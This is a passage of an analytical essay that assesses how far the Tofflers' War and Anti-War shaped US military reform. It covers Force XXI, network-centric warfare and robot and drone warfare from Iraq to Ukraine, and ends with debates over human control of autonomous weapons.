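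This is the Tofflers' argument in outline, and Sullivan and Dubik also borrow their word "demassification". Sullivan and Dubik's list of industrial principles, which includes standardisation, synchronisation and centralisation, comes largely from *The Third Wave*. Seventeen of the monograph's 42 notes cite a book by the Tofflers, but only five cite *War and Anti-War*, mostly for minor points such as the coexistence of agrarian, industrial and information societies. Sullivan and Dubik rely at least as much on business writers to explain how the new economy works. Fourteen notes cite *The Virtual Corporation* (1992), by William Davidow and Michael Malone, and seven cite the management theorist Peter Drucker. Sullivan and Dubik could have written most of the monograph from these other books without reading *War and Anti-War*.

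One of the five notes is circular. Sullivan and Dubik write that the Army has reinvented itself before and cite *War and Anti-War* as evidence, but the Tofflers got their account of that reform from the Army's own generals.

Sullivan and Dubik also limit the theory by holding that the conduct of war will change while its nature stays the same. People will still fight out of fear, hatred, greed and ambition, war will still be bloody and subject to chance, and technology may even thicken what the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz called the fog of war. That possibility is hard to reconcile with their promise of "near-complete" information about both sides. If the fog may thicken, a commander can't count on the shared picture that the case for a smaller army depends on.

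### An army that was shrinking anyway

By 1994 the Army had cut its total strength from 2 million to 1.5 million and its active divisions from 18 to 12, and its budget had fallen by about 40 percent. Sullivan and Dubik nevertheless described the transformation as "in a very real sense, growth". Tilford's *The Revolution in Military Affairs* names both lower defence spending and the microprocessor as driving forces of the RMA. King (1995), in *Force XXI and the American Way of War*, argues that Americans have long preferred to attack and destroy the enemy's army with overwhelming resources, and that new technology let the Army keep doing so with fewer soldiers, giving it a way "to avoid changing its approach to warfare".

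The dates also count against the book as a cause of the reforms. Sullivan and Dubik published *Land Warfare in the 21st Century* in February 1993, months before *War and Anti-War* appeared. *Land Warfare* already contained the main military forecasts: more lethal weapons, more precise fire, digital links between units, greater power for small formations, and a contest between hiding and finding. The Army reprinted it in 1995 in Sullivan and Dubik's *Envisioning Future Warfare*, whose preface calls the collected essays the "intellectual predecessors" of Force XXI.

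The Tofflers' earlier book, *The Third Wave*, may have had more effect on military reform than *War and Anti-War*. General Starry commissioned the study AirLand Battle 2000 in 1980 after reading *The Third Wave*, and King traces many of Force XXI's ideas to that study, so an indirect influence is plausible.

*War and Anti-War* mostly gave the Army a vocabulary for decisions it was already making. None of these papers traces a weapon, a unit or a budget to the book. The vocabulary made a reform that owed much to budget cuts look like a step in the progress of civilisation. It also encouraged bad history, such as the claim in *Army Focus 94* that Robert E. Lee won at Chancellorsville in 1863 because he had "won his information war". DiNardo and Hughes answer that the Union commander, Joseph Hooker, knew as much about Lee's movements as Lee knew about his. Hooker mistook Lee's movements for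 a retreat, and a subordinate ignored Hooker's order to prepare for an attack.

### The digital brigade

The Army tested the shared picture in March 1997 in an experiment called Task Force XXI. A brigade of the 4th Infantry Division went to Fort Irwin with computers and digital radios in hundreds of its vehicles. The screens showed each crew its own position, the positions of friendly units and any reported enemy. The brigade fought mock battles against Fort Irwin's resident opposing force, which had long practice on that ground.

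Evaluators looked for gains in lethality, survivability and operational tempo. In 1998 the General Accounting Office relayed the official finding that there was no compelling evidence of an increase in any of them. The equipment was immature, the soldiers had had too little time to train with it, and many digital messages never arrived. These problems make the experiment a poor test of what a working network could do. But the Army had presented Force XXI as a change already under way, and the digital brigade showed no clear advantage in its first large trial. The Army still made the 4th Infantry Division its first digital division.

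### From the supermarket to the battlefield

The Navy produced the most ambitious version of the theory. In January 1998 Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka, a Pentagon specialist in information systems, set out *network-centric warfare* in the US Naval Institute's journal *Proceedings*. This doctrine holds that linking sensors, commanders and weapons multiplies fighting power. They wrote that "nations make war the same way they make wealth", which is nearly word for word what Toffler had told *Wired* five years earlier. They offered it as a general observation, and by 1998 the Tofflers' thesis had become a common starting point for strategists.

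Their business examples included Wal-Mart, which had already become a favourite model at the Pentagon. Munro (1997), in *Just-in-Time Warfare*, reported a senior defence official's hope that the military could use information networks to deliver supplies as Wal-Mart did. Cebrowski and Garstka applied the comparison to combat. Wal-Mart passed sales data from its tills to its suppliers, who could restock the shelves without waiting for a central office to place an order. Military units that shared the same picture of the battlefield could likewise coordinate their attacks without waiting for orders.

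A second business idea was "lock-out". The VHS video format gained an early lead over its rival Betamax, and that lead reinforced itself until Betamax could not recover. Cebrowski and Garstka hoped that fast, well-informed attacks at the start of a war would close off an enemy's options in the same way. Colonel T. X. Hammes of the Marine Corps objected in *War Isn't A Rational Business*. He took them to be promising dominance so total that enemies would have no choice but to submit, and noted that they supported this with business studies. The comparison fails here because a defeated army, unlike a company that loses a market and stops competing in it, can hide its weapons and begin a different kind of war.

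Lasting dominance is also hard to reconcile with the thesis about wealth. If an information economy produces the new way of fighting, every country with such an economy can have it. The Project on Defense Alternatives' *Reflections on the Revolution in Military Affairs* made a similar point in 1994. The Cold War's decisive weapons used technology with few commercial applications, so a rich government could stay ahead by spending more. Information technology comes mainly from private firms, and any large, advanced economy will have it. Two armies with equally good sensors and long-range weapons might both have to hide, as armies did in the trenches of the First World War, and it's possible that neither would win.

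In *Crack in the Foundation*, a 2003 paper for the Army War College, Colonel H. R. McMaster argued that the defence planners behind these reforms had come to assume "dominant knowledge", or near-certainty about the enemy, and that no sensor could supply it. McMaster had led a cavalry troop at 73 Easting, where thermal sights had given the Americans a major advantage. But an enemy hides, deceives and changes his plans in response to what he sees, and much of what matters in war is political and psychological. Planners who count on near-certainty may build a force that is too small and too dependent on long-range fire to cope when the enemy surprises it.

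### Iraq after 2003

The invasion of Iraq gave both sides some evidence. American forces took Baghdad in three weeks in the spring of 2003, and many units carried satellite-linked trackers, developed from the Force XXI computers, that showed the positions of other friendly units. The network was much worse at locating Iraqi forces. David Talbot reported in *Technology Review* in 2004 that Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone, whose battalion seized a bridge over the Euphrates on the way to Baghdad, had almost no information about the bridge's defenders. He then received a warning that one Iraqi brigade was approaching, and three attacked during the night. His battalion won with tanks, artillery and air support.

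The insurgency that followed was a harder test. Its fighters lived among civilians, planted roadside bombs and had no central headquarters whose destruction would have stopped them. They set off explosives with mobile phones and spread their videos on the internet. Arquilla and Ronfeldt had expected small groups to gain from the new technology in roughly this way, so their version of the information-age argument fits Iraq much better than the promise of lock-out does.

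Cebrowski, by then director of the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation, defended the programme in the foreword to the office's *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare*. He called the recent progress in networking he saw in Afghanistan and Iraq "most encouraging", but admitted that much work remained. The speed of the Iraq invasion partly supports him. A defender could add that political decisions, such as disbanding the Iraqi army, did more to feed the insurgency than any fault in a network. But the belief that information could make up for fewer troops had made a small invasion force look sufficient, and it was too small to keep order afterwards.

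The Tofflers had argued that knowledge can substitute for materials. In Iraqi towns, the Americans needed to know who had planted a bomb and which neighbours would talk about it. They learned this mainly from residents, by keeping soldiers in the streets long enough to earn their trust. In 2007 the United States sent about 30,000 more troops to Iraq and moved many units from large bases into neighbourhoods.

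## Robot weapons: the forecast and what followed

In the chapter "Robot Wars", the Tofflers argued that machines would automate the battlefield as they had automated the factory. In Spinuzzi's summary, human soldiers would remain as the "varsity squad", the top team saved for important games. In its description of the book, the publisher promised intelligent weapons that, once programmed, would decide for themselves when to fire and at whom. That is close to the present meaning of an *autonomous weapon*, which, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

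### What the book forecast, and whose ideas these were

Reviewers in 1993 and 1994 were struck mostly by the machines. Publishers Weekly highlighted battlefield robots and pilotless combat aircraft. Winder also described ant-sized robots that would swarm into an enemy installation and destroy it, mines that would dart across the ground towards a passing vehicle, and armour that would fly out to meet an incoming missile.

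The main argument for robots was that they would put fewer soldiers in danger. The Tofflers also expected future battlefields to be too toxic for human, or "soft-skin," troops. But according to Gleeson and Worley, they called military robots highly controversial and noted that armies would have to overcome moral and ethical objections before using them on a large scale. In Gleeson and Worley's paraphrase, the Tofflers treat these objections as a cause of delay rather than a reason to reject robots.

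*Moths to the Flame*, another popular book of the 1990s, set out two objections to robot weapons. The first was that humans would have little control, because they would decide only whether to start the fighting and machines would make the countless decisions that followed. The second was that robots would not fight only each other. A war that destroyed only machines would settle nothing, so each side would try to hurt the other's people.

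The comparison with the factory is the Tofflers' own, since it applies their thesis about wealth and war. Many of the ideas for devices came from generals and strategists they had talked to. Gleeson and Worley describe this part of the book as a collection of the couple's thoughts and those "of other futurists and strategists", without saying which are whose. The ant-sized robots are therefore better evidence of what weapons planners were discussing around 1992 than of what the Tofflers expected.

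### An old forecast with a new explanation

Robot weapons were a familiar subject by 1993. A Stanford University reading list includes "Birth of the Killer Robots", a *Newsweek* article from June 1984, and a January 1985 article in the computer magazine *Byte* on autonomous weapons and human responsibility. *War Without Men* (Bottoms, 1990), published in the *Naval War College Review*, discussed robots on the future battlefield. Six months before the Tofflers' book came out, Warner (1993) reviewed an earlier book, *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines*, and suggested that technically advanced powers might soon spare even their sergeants. In *May the Smartest Machine Win*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil also drew on the Gulf War to forecast computerised war, in which robot drones map enemy troops and computers help pilots find their targets.

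The US Army had commissioned a much larger forecast, the National Research Council's *STAR 21* (1992). Eight panels, staffed mostly from industry, imagined how new technology might change the Army's equipment. They expected unmanned systems and intelligent sensors to increase the flow of information in battle. According to Hurst Publishers' *The Coming of 'Killer Robots'*, the study concluded that the unmanned system would probably replace the tank as the core weapon, and that robots would walk and run on the battlefield by 2020. The National Research Council also predicted that the weapons of 2012 would have "completely outmoded" those of 1992. This was wrong, as the Army still relies on the Abrams tank it used in the Gulf War, though with newer electronics.

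Some weapons could already fire without a human command. Since 1980 the US Navy had been fitting ships with Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can detect and shoot at incoming missiles automatically. The Tofflers' contribution was to connect such weapons to a theory of economic change and tell a very large audience about them.

### Little sign of influence on policy

There is almost no evidence that *War and Anti-War* shaped American policy on autonomous weapons. The main programmes are older than the book. AFCEA, an association for military electronics, reports that Clinton Kelly founded a robotics programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in the 1980s. According to Brookings' *Military Robots and the Laws of War*, the Army planned to spend $560 million on 780 Aquila reconnaissance drones, but by 1987 it had spent more than $1 billion on a few prototypes. It then cancelled the programme.

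Later advocates of robots argued from other premises. In *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics on the Battlefields of 2020?*, an Army War College paper, van Joolen (2000) based his case on the growth of computing power and on research at DARPA and the Navy. He calculated that if computers kept doubling in speed every year, an ordinary PC would match the brain's processing power between 2017 and 2034. Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary who put autonomy at the centre of Pentagon planning from 2014, called his programme the Third Offset Strategy, after the Cold War offset strategies, the second of which had alarmed Marshal Ogarkov. In a retrospective, Overton credits the Tofflers with influencing military thinkers in the 1980s but does not trace any robot or rule to them.

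### The forecast against the war in Ukraine

The forecast has been more accurate than most of its kind. Pilotless combat aircraft arrived first. In 2001, an American Predator drone, flown remotely by a crew, fired missiles in Afghanistan. The US Air Force has since commissioned jets that fly themselves alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics flew the first of these in August 2025, and Anduril flew its own in October.

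Ukraine and Russia have gone furthest in automating the battlefield. Their most common robot weapon is the first-person-view drone, a small craft with a camera and an explosive charge that a pilot in video goggles steers into the target. In March 2025 Ukraine's defence ministry announced plans to buy about 4.5 million of them that year, three times as many as in 2024, for some $2.6 billion, or less than $600 each. In *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025), Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. They also found that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian first-person-view drones never reached their targets.

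Radio jamming causes many of these failures, and armies counter it mainly with fibre-optic cables and autonomy. Brookings recalls that American ground robots of the 1980s trailed fibre-optic lines that an enemy could cut with scissors. Since 2024 both armies in Ukraine have flown drones on such lines for ten kilometres or more, because jamming does not affect them. With autonomy, the pilot marks a target on the screen, and software on the drone follows it for the last stretch even if the radio link fails.

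Kateryna Bondar reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that this kind of guidance raised the success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. If each attempt is independent, a crew with a 15 percent chance per drone needs 15 drones to be 90 percent sure of at least one hit, while a crew with a 75 percent chance needs two. In 2025 the Pentagon paid the company Auterion about $50 million to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits. The order is large, but tiny compared with 4.5 million drones. With most such kits a person still chooses the target, and weapons that decide for themselves "at whom to fire" remain the exception.

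Robots have fallen furthest short of the promise to spare soldiers. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade reported that it had taken a Russian position, and prisoners, using only drones and ground robots. Such an attack spares the attacker's infantry, but the enemy has drones too, and they have made it deadly to move anywhere within several kilometres of the front. Britain's defence ministry estimated in June 2025 that Russia alone had suffered a million killed and wounded.

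Robot weapons have also been used against civilians. Gartzke argued in *Blood and Robots* (2019) that violence may shift towards civilians as machines replace soldiers, because destroying machines puts less pressure on an enemy than killing people does. This is close to the second objection in *Moths to the Flame*. In May 2025, a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone crews around Kherson had hunted civilians, and that the killings were crimes against humanity. One campaign doesn't prove that using machines shifts violence towards civilians, and Russia also attacked civilians with older weapons. But it does show that accurate weapons protect civilians only if the people choosing the targets want to protect them.

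Ant-sized robots that destroy installations exist only in fiction. Israel's Trophy system is, in a sense, the flying armour. It detects a missile approaching a tank and fires a burst of metal at it without waiting for the crew. Israeli tanks have used it in combat since 2011.

### Precision by the million

Ukraine and Russia make cheap, precise drones in industrial quantities, which poses a problem for the Tofflers' theory. *War and Anti-War* assigns mass production to the Second Wave and precision to the Third. As Overton quotes them, the Tofflers held that Second Wave war "was racing towards obsolescence". They expected demassification, the move away from uniform output, to reach the battlefield, where a few precise weapons would replace many crude ones.

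The war in Ukraine can be read as refuting demassification. Guidance became so cheap that both armies bought far more guided weapons and used them up like shells, instead of making do with fewer weapons. On the night of 7 September 2025 Russia launched about 810 long-range drones at Ukraine, a raid on a Second World War scale. The armies also look industrial, with conscripts in trenches along a front of more than a thousand kilometres.

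A defender of the Tofflers could answer that large output need not be uniform. Around 500 Ukrainian firms make drones, many of them in small workshops, and they alter their designs every few weeks as the enemy changes its jamming. Front-line units modify the drones they receive. Since 2025 they have also earned points for filmed hits, which they spend on the models they want in an online marketplace. This resembles the Tofflers' customised economy, with short production runs for particular customers. Each drone also still goes to a target that someone has chosen, unlike the bombs in a saturation raid.

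The second reading describes the workshops well but leaves out their suppliers. Most of the motors, batteries and cameras come from factories, largely Chinese, that make identical parts by the million, which is why customised drones are cheap. The Tofflers allowed for old and new coexisting in the Gulf, but here the two waves depend on each other. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Healthy Skepticism about the Future of Disruptive Technology and Modern War* (2019) fits this evidence better. In its account, military revolutions add to earlier ones without ever fully displacing them, and a coming "Autonomous Revolution" will merge the industrial and information revolutions.

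The United States has been catching up in robot weapons, which also fits the theory poorly. If armies fight the way their societies make wealth, the country with the world's richest information economy should have led. In August 2023 the Pentagon promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years through its Replicator programme, but by August 2025 it had delivered hundreds. Its 2026 budget request included $13.4 billion for autonomy. Under a programme it opened to bidders in December 2025, it planned to pay about $5,000 each for a first order of 30,000 attack drones, falling to $2,300 each for a last order of 150,000. Even the lower price is about four times what Ukraine expected to pay.

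In early 2026 American forces attacked Iran with LUCAS, a long-range drone that costs about $35,000. Its designers had copied it from Iran's Shahed. Iran, a poorer country under sanctions, had developed the Shahed because it could not afford a modern air force, and Ukraine had turned to small drones when it ran short of artillery shells. Need explains who adopted these weapons first better than the type of economy does. Need also led the US Army to devise AirLand Battle, for a war in which it expected to be outnumbered.

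### A slower road from economy to army

In *Engines of Power*, the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe (2021) argue more carefully that economic change reshapes military power. They focus on general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, which improve many kinds of work and prompt further inventions. Unlike the Tofflers' argument, theirs does not depend on war resembling work. They predict that such a technology will affect armies broadly but after a long delay, and that much of its effect will be indirect, through a more productive economy. They expect countries with a strong industrial base in the technology to gain most.

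Electricity is a precedent for the slow adoption of robot weapons. Navies had electric searchlights in the nineteenth century, but radar came only in the 1930s. Factories also electrified slowly, with electric motors supplying about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American manufacturing in 1899 and about half by 1920. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. An army that adds AI to its existing units may likewise gain little until it changes its training, supply and command.

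Ding and Dafoe expect AI to follow a similar course. Electricity took about forty years from its first wide commercial use to reach its full military effect. If AI took as long, counting from the machine learning advances of 2012, its full military effect would arrive in the 2050s.

The evidence still favours Ding and Dafoe's prediction of delay, which concerns the military as a whole institution. Replicator missed its target although the technology existed, and most drones in Ukraine still need a pilot. First-person-view drones went from improvised weapons to millions a year in about three years, which can make the predicted pace look far too slow, but they are one application, and armies at war have long adopted single weapons quickly. Ding and Dafoe's point about industry also holds up, since both sides in Ukraine depend on Chinese parts.

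The best reason to expect a faster pace with AI than with electricity is that AI can do some of the supporting work that slows adoption. It can write software, plan supplies and help engineers, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. But AI cannot make a military service give up the units and careers it values, and the Tofflers thought that kind of resistance very hard to overcome.

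### Who decides to fire

The Pentagon's rule on these weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012 and was revised in January 2023. The revised version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. "Appropriate" is a broad term, and a commander who sends a weapon to search an area for tanks has used judgment, even though nobody will see the particular tank before the weapon hits it. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, with exemptions that include certain defences against missile attack.

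Governments have spent more than a decade discussing an international rule on robot weapons. A group of government experts meeting under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had a mandate to draft the elements of an agreement and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. Its 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. In November 2025, 156 states in a General Assembly committee voted for a resolution urging the group to finish its work with a view to negotiations. Five voted against, including the United States and Russia.

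The United States and China have gone a little further in their talks. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reported that, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, China's account of the talks called for AI to stay "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026), which uses the Trump administration's abbreviation for AI, reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. The word "involved" is also weak, because it could cover an officer who approves a machine's list of targets without checking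 it.

In the United States, the AI company Anthropic sought contractual assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, The Next Web reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation. In September, an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).
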